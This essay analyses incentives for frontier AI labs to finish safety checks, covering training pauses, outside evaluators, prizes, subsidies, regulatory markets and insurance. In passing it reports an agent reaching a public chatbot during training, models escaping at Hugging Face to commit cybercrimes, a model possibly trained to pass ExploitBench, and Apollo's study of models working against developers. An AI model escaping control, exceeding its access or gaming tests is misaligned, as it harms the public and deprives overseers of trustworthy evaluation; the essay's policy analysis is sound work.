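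Pausing or delaying training deals with the internal risk more directly. OpenAI did so for two weeks in the summer. In September it suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models after further incidents, including one in which an agent reached a public chatbot during a training task. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier training run based on trial and error. Ideally the document would be a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, like those the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, and its guidelines are still at an early stage.

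Anthropic's delay to its next model also comes before training. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that the company moved more than 100 extra employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It also began waiting 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. These measures are stronger signs of effort than the delay alone, though all the figures come from Anthropic.

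### Attempts to make waiting mutual

OpenAI suspended training in September without knowing whether other labs were applying comparable standards. It later cited the decision as a safety choice that had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Over the same months, company leaders, researchers and the White House tried to get the labs to hold back together.

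The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" came first, in July. A letter like this puts its signatories on record, but it doesn't oblige a company to delay a model or give anyone the power to check. Amodei went further in an essay on 12 September, arguing that the industry should slow down and promising that Anthropic would give outside evaluators permanent access like that of its employees. Altman made the same promise for OpenAI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said the direction was right but the details still needed work.

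All four leaders supported slower development, but the only specific promise was about access, and only Anthropic and OpenAI made it. An evaluator working inside a company can see whether it finished its tests, but the promise doesn't commit either company to a slower schedule.

OpenAI began to carry out its promise on 16 November, when it signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Depending on their task, assessors can see unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. Apollo has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encouraged models to work against their developers and whether anyone would notice if they did. It will publish two reports.

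OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals limit what readers can judge. It can publish what it learns from talking to an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.

Researchers complained that this was much less than employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to staff (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantial conversation. OpenAI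 replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

The restriction on conversations matters because the data may not show that a planned check was never done. Staff would know, but they may be reluctant to say so if the company is involved in the conversation. Even so, OpenAI has given outsiders more access than a test of a finished model allows. After testing o3, METR had concluded that tests of finished models can offer only limited assurance.

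On 29 September, six companies signed the White House accord on safety controls and audits. The accord is voluntary, so the government can't penalise a company for ignoring it, and Gan's analysis found that it would not slow the race. A company that has made two overlapping promises can also claim success under the easier one. OpenAI presents its four assessors as fulfilling the accord. Mowshowitz finds this plausible but notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge, which promised more.

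None of these steps lets an outsider stop a release. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that control requires someone with the power to stop a system, and that this power is only a claim until someone has used or tested it. By that standard, OpenAI's leaders showed real control over GPT-6.1 Astra, because the company held the model back. Outside assessors have no such control, however good their access is.

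Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a first step that a lab could take without waiting for its rivals. The lab would publish how long it takes to build a system and how long it takes to check it, and name the person responsible for each important decision. This would give outsiders some of the information they lacked about GPT-4o and o3. A lab could still report a long testing period in which its testers did very little, so the figures would be more useful if an assessor confirmed them.

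In his second essay, on 30 November, Amodei called for a law that would give governments the power they lack to stop a release. It would require companies to assess risks before they train a new model or use it internally, and would let authorities block models that pose an unacceptable risk. It would also make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. This wait would apply to internal use, which a ban on public release does not restrict. Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei proposed for all companies.

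Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a different proposal a few hours later. They want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Each company would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before its models cross a limit. They would decide when a model has reached a limit partly by using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure has problems. Perplexity scores are hard to compare between labs, and they miss improvements that come from letting a model reason step by step. OpenAI has published its own scores, but it calculated them with internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI also left open who would enforce the limits. A company might cross one early without anyone noticing, while its rivals kept waiting.

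## Prizes, subsidies and insurance for finished safety work

Under most of the laws and commitments described so far, a company that skips its safety work risks a penalty. Governments, insurers or even rivals could instead pay for the work, or charge a company more if it hasn't done it. Somebody then has to decide what counts as finished and check that the work meets that standard, because a company that can earn money with a weak test has a reason to run one.

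### A second prize

A government could offer a prize for advanced AI that falls short of artificial general intelligence (AGI), so that a lab that lost the race to AGI would still earn something. The same idea applies to a race to release. In the earlier example of two labs, skipping the check cost a lab $3 million more than doing it, so checking was stable only if the prize for releasing first was $6 million or less. With a first prize of $10 million, checking is still stable if the government pays $4 million to whichever lab comes second. Labs that tie share both prizes and get $7 million each. A lab that skips the check alone gets $10 million, and the $3 million it gains only equals the extra cost of skipping. In general, checking is stable if half the gap between the two prizes is no more than that extra cost.

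A prize for the lab that comes second reduces the advantage of coming first, so labs have less to gain by cutting corners. The government could award it without inspecting the safety work, but would then also pay any lab that skipped its checks and still came second.

A second prize also makes the race more rewarding, which can draw in more money. For example, suppose a lab spends as much on AGI as it can without expecting a loss. Each unit of spending costs a tenth of what AGI would be worth to the lab, and spending *x* units gives it a 0.3*x*/(1 + *x*) chance of success. It spends 2 units and succeeds 20% of the time. Then the government adds a prize for a lesser system, worth 40% of the value of AGI. The lab has a 0.5*x*/(1 + *x*) chance of building that system instead. It now spends 4 units, and its chance of building AGI rises to 24%.

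Nothing in this example makes labs spend the extra money on better and safer systems, as supporters hope they would. A government could attach conditions by buying only AI that meets its safety requirements. It could also tax the winner of the race at a rate that depends on how unsafe its AGI is. In the example without a second prize, a 50% tax cuts the lab's spending from 2 units to 0.5 and its chance of success from 20% to 10%. But to set the rate, the government would have to inspect the AGI to measure how safe it was, and a second prize avoids that inspection.

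### Rewards and punishments from rivals

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) compares rewards for safe developers with punishments for unsafe ones. It uses the theoretical race on which the behavioural experiment was later based. A firm that skips precautions develops *s* times as fast as a safe firm but may suffer a disaster that wipes out its earnings. The table shows what happens without rewards or punishments when *s* is 1.5.

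| Chance of disaster for an unsafe firm | Better for the firms together | What firms learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Skip precautions | Skip them |
| 33% to 78% | Take precautions | Skip them |
| Above 78% | Take precautions | Take them |

Intervention is needed only when the risk of disaster falls between two boundaries. The lower boundary is 1 − 1/*s*. When *s* is 1.5, two unsafe firms finish 1.5 times as fast as two safe ones, so they do better on average unless the risk of disaster is at least a third. The upper boundary is 1 − 1/(3*s*), the risk at which a firm would choose precautions if it thought its rival equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

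The rewards and punishments come from other firms in the race, not from a government. A safe firm can slow an unsafe rival by reporting its misconduct or refusing to share knowledge with it, but this also slows the safe firm. If the unsafe rival loses three-quarters of its speed and the safe firm loses the same amount of speed, the safe firm makes no progress. Even then, the upper boundary falls from 78% to about 56% by the model's formulas, because the unsafe rival needs about four times as long to collect its prize.

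Punishment does harm in the low-risk range if it sets the punisher back only slightly and slows the rival a lot. Safe firms then win races that unsafe ones would have won, and firms take precautions even though they would collectively earn more without them. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

A safe firm rewards another safe firm by speeding it up, for example by lending it staff. This improves safety only if it speeds up the recipient more than it slows the giver. If help adds 1 to the recipient's speed and reduces the helper's by 0.5, the upper boundary falls to 67%. Helpers remain rare, because safe firms that accept help without giving any do better, but they make it easier for safe firms to displace unsafe ones. Rewards did not cause over-regulation in the model. Han and colleagues therefore favour rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and punishments when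 the risk is clearly high.

That advice comes from a model in which a disaster harms only the firm that took the risk, so the calculation of what is "better" leaves out everyone outside the race. If there were a 30% chance of a disaster that also hurt the public, precautions that count as over-regulation in the model could be well worth the delay.

As in the experiment, each firm can see whether its rival took precautions in the last round. In practice, however, a lab could fake its tests and receive the help without slowing down. OpenAI also seems unlikely to lend engineers to Anthropic as a reward for a thorough evaluation. A government or a fund paid for by the whole industry would be a more plausible source of rewards, though it would also have to tell real tests from fake ones.

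### Paying the inspectors

Another approach is to pay the regulators who check safety work. In a regulatory market, the government sets safety targets and requires each AI company to hire a licensed private regulator to test whether the company meets them. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) examines how the government should pay these regulators.

In the model, a "bounty incentive" that pays regulators for each unsafe company they catch fails, although it seems efficient because the government pays only for results. Companies can see how good their regulator is, and many behave safely only if it is good. A regulator that invests in better tests therefore finds no unsafe companies to catch and can't recover its costs.

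Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives" instead. The government pays every regulator and takes the money back if the regulator misses unsafe behaviour. The next table uses their main figures. A careful regulator spends 1 unit more than a careless one and catches 60% of unsafe companies, while a careless one catches none. The government pays each regulator 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty: careful regulator earns | Bounty: careless regulator earns | Vigilant: careful regulator earns | Vigilant: careless regulator earns |
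|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe only if the regulator is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

The top row matters most, because there a careful regulator changes what companies do. Vigilant incentives, unlike bounties, make it worth the regulator's while to be careful in that case. The middle row shows a weakness of vigilant incentives. Once all companies are safe, a careless regulator has no unsafe companies to miss and keeps the whole payment, so regulators can become complacent and unsafe behaviour can return.

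The scheme also depends on the government finding out what its regulators missed, which the table assumes always happens. If the government discovered only a quarter of the failures, a careless regulator would keep its payment three times out of four, and the payment would have to exceed 4 units instead of 1 for careful work to be more profitable than careless work. A failure to test for a rare danger might stay hidden for years.

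Vigilant incentives also cause some over-regulation, but much less than a government regulator that inspects everyone equally well. Private regulators stop investing where they can't change companies' behaviour, so they interfere less when the risk is low and speed is valuable. Like Han and colleagues' model, the basic model leaves out harm to others. Bova and colleagues find a much stronger case for their scheme if that harm is large, for instance a fifth of what society gains from having the AI sooner.

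They also expect companies to pay more to regulators who seem likely to judge them favourably. The Gujarat audit trial removed this temptation by no longer letting plants choose their own auditors. A regulatory market still lets companies choose their regulators, because competition for customers is supposed to produce better tests. The government would have to take back enough payments from careless regulators to outweigh what companies would pay for leniency.

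Bounties for breaking a model's safeguards, like the one Anthropic runs for its weapons filters, avoid part of the problem with paying inspectors for the violations they find. A company can behave well while a good inspector is watching, but its filters stay the same no matter who attacks them. Bova and colleagues warn that private regulators paid by results might invent or exaggerate violations. Jailbreaks are harder to invent or exaggerate because the company can test whether they work.

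A bounty pays for finding a fault rather than for completing a search. If 50 people each have an independent 2% chance of finding a particular jailbreak, there is a 64% chance that at least one of them will find it. If the reward attracts only five people, the chance is 10%. An unclaimed bounty is therefore weak evidence of safety unless outsiders know how many skilled people tried. The company can also limit which attacks qualify, or open the bounty only after release. Competitions to design safety benchmarks pay researchers to invent tests, but labs still have to run them.

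### Cheaper computing

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows why subsidizing computing power may not lead to more safety tests, even though the tests use it. In the paper's model, developers buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. The subsidy, which could come from a government or a cloud provider, lowers the price for either use, and a developer doesn't have to finish any safety work to receive it.

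The odds that a developer avoids a disaster are proportional to

(safety computing)^*α* ÷ (performance)^*θ*,

and performance is proportional to (performance computing)^*β*. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If a developer doubles its computing for both purposes, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(*α* − *θβ*).

With *α* and *β* both at 0.5 and an initial 10% chance of disaster, doubling all computing cuts the chance to 8.5% if *θ* is 0.5 but raises it to 11.7% if *θ* is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues found the same dividing line when identical developers chose their own spending. If *θ* is greater than *α*/*β*, cheaper computing for everyone makes a disaster more likely, and a higher price would make it less likely.

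A subsidy for a single developer can do better, but only if it is very large. The developer then gets so far ahead that its rivals can hardly compete, so it can spend heavily on safety. A moderate subsidy may only intensify the race. The result also assumes the reward for winning is fixed. A developer that gained more by making its AI more capable might keep spending on performance even without a close rival.

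Giving the subsidy to the more careful developer reliably helps only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner's system can cause a disaster. If their views differ only slightly, the subsidy can make matters worse. If the more careful developer is instead the one that expects to lose more from a disaster, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, because a careless developer that falls behind cuts safety more sharply to catch up than a careful one does. These findings come from computer solutions for many sets of values, not from proofs.

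Jensen and colleagues suggest future research on discounts for developers that commit to a level of safety. Limiting the discount to computing used for safety would help, but developers could partly evade the condition. For example, a lab that already uses 10 units of computing for safety might receive another 10 that it may use only for safety. It could then move its original 10 units to performance and still satisfy the rule. To prevent this, the provider would have to require a total of 20 units for safety and check how the lab used all of its computing. Even then, the discount would reward effort, and a lab could meet the requirement by running an easy test many times.

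### When an insurer has reason to demand checks

An insurer has a direct reason to care about a company's safety work, because it pays when something goes wrong. But insurance also gives the company less reason to be careful, a problem economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) asks in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* when the insurer's efforts to improve safety outweigh this effect. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which could gain if more AI is insured, though it did not fund the research.

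Insurers can charge riskier customers more, make them pay part of each loss, monitor what they do and refuse to cover those that don't follow certain practices. An insurer could require a lab to finish a list of evaluations before cover for a new model begins. If the law also required that cover before release, the insurer could block a model's release, which OpenAI's outside assessors can't do.

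The usual argument for compulsory insurance is that companies have too little reason to prevent damage they couldn't pay for. Take a company with $5 billion of assets and a 1% chance each year of causing a $20 billion accident. It can lose no more than it owns, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. An insurer that covered the whole accident would have to charge at least $200 million a year. Suppose a safeguard costing $60 million a year halves the risk. An uninsured company would save only $25 million a year by adopting it, so it has no financial reason to do so. If the company were insured, the safeguard could cut its premium by $100 million a year and would be worth buying.

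This company would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because it would pay $200 million to avoid a $50 million loss. The premium also has to depend on the safeguard, so the insurer must be able to tell whether the company has it and whether it works. Trout cites research that found that companies unable to pay for environmental damage take less care, and that compulsory insurance can help.

The argument is weaker for catastrophic losses because the insurer's own loss is also limited. Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion for one company. If an accident did $500 billion of damage, an insurer with that limit would pay 4% of it. A check that halved a 1% chance of that accident would save society $2.5 billion in expected damage but save the insurer only $100 million. If the check cost $300 million, the insurer would have no financial reason to demand it.

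The largest developers also don't need insurance to pay a $20 billion claim, since Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each have net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Trout expects compulsory insurance to correct this problem mainly for smaller companies, among which he counted Anthropic, whose annualised revenue was about $2 billion at the time.

He sees other reasons for large developers to insure. Founders may be overconfident, and an insurer has a reason to correct them because it loses money if it shares their optimism. Each lab also hopes that others will pay for safety research that benefits everyone. Insurers have solved a similar problem with cars by jointly funding an institute that develops safety technology and publishes crash ratings. An insurer covering several AI labs could pay for a test that no single lab would build.

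Existing policies give insurers little reason to push labs to test for catastrophic dangers, because an insurer does not lose money when a lab fails to test for a danger the policy excludes. According to Trout, these policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, and they limit the payment for any one claim. Insurers have also begun to add AI exclusions to ordinary policies.

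Insurers and their customers can also game insurance. Trout describes insurers that underpriced cover to win customers, encouraged box-ticking or helped customers hide information. A lab that could choose among many insurers might look for the one that required the fewest checks. He therefore proposes that the law require cover only for catastrophes and encourage a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by its customers. The law would also forbid labs from insuring themselves through companies they own.

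In a mutual insurer with three equal members, each lab would bear a third of any insured loss that another caused, so it would have a reason to insist that the others finish their tests. But all three would also save money by agreeing on weak standards if no disaster followed, so a government would still need to review the list of checks.

Trout expects insurance to reduce accidents but not deliberate attacks. One of his examples is a model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes, much as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face a few months later. He considers insurance especially promising for accidents like this, which hurt people who aren't customers, because they can't punish the company by buying from a rival.

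### A prize for passing a test

None of the proposals above would pay a developer directly for completing a full set of checks before release. Insurance comes closest, if the insurer makes the checks a condition of cover. A government could offer such a payment, but it would have to avoid rewarding the wrong thing.

Suppose a new model has a 30% chance of containing a dangerous fault. A thorough test costs the lab $2 million and finds 90% of such faults. An easy test costs $0.5 million and finds 20% of them, all of which the thorough test would also find. Neither test gives false alarms, so the model has a 73% chance of passing the thorough test and a 94% chance of passing the easy one. The table shows what the lab earns on average from each test, leaving aside the release and any accident.

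| Rule for payment | Thorough test | Easy test |
|---|---|---|
| No payment | −$2 million | −$0.5 million |
| $5 million for passing a test the lab chooses | $1.65 million | $4.2 million |
| The same, but an independent checker repeats the thorough test and cancels the prize if the model fails | $1.65 million | $3.15 million |
| $5 million for completing the thorough test, pass or fail, with a checker examining half of all claims | $3 million | $2 million |

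The prize for passing strengthens the lab's incentive to choose the easy test, because it pays the lab for not finding faults. The easy test is worth $1.5 million more to the lab than the thorough test without the prize, and $2.55 million more with it. A larger prize would widen the gap. If the lab switches from the thorough test to the easy one, the chance that it releases a model with an undetected fault rises from 3% to 24%.

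If an independent checker runs the thorough test, the lab no longer earns extra for missing faults, but it still saves $1.5 million by running the easy test itself, so it could leave the thorough testing to the checker. That may be acceptable if the checker finishes before release and can block it. If the checker reports weeks later, customers will already be using the model.

Under the last rule, the lab earns the same whether or not it finds a fault, so it has no reason to look less carefully. The checker only has to establish that the lab ran the agreed test properly. If a lab caught cheating loses the payment, examining just over 30% of claims is enough to make the thorough test the lab's better choice. Someone other than the lab must appoint the checker, and the checker must decide which claims to examine.

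Whoever pays would also need to keep some test questions secret and replace them regularly, because a lab that knows the questions in advance can train its model to pass them. OpenAI's testers feared this might have happened with Astra on ExploitBench. And because the lab collects the money even when its model fails, it could finish every check, find a serious fault and release the model anyway. A separate rule is needed to make the lab act on the results.
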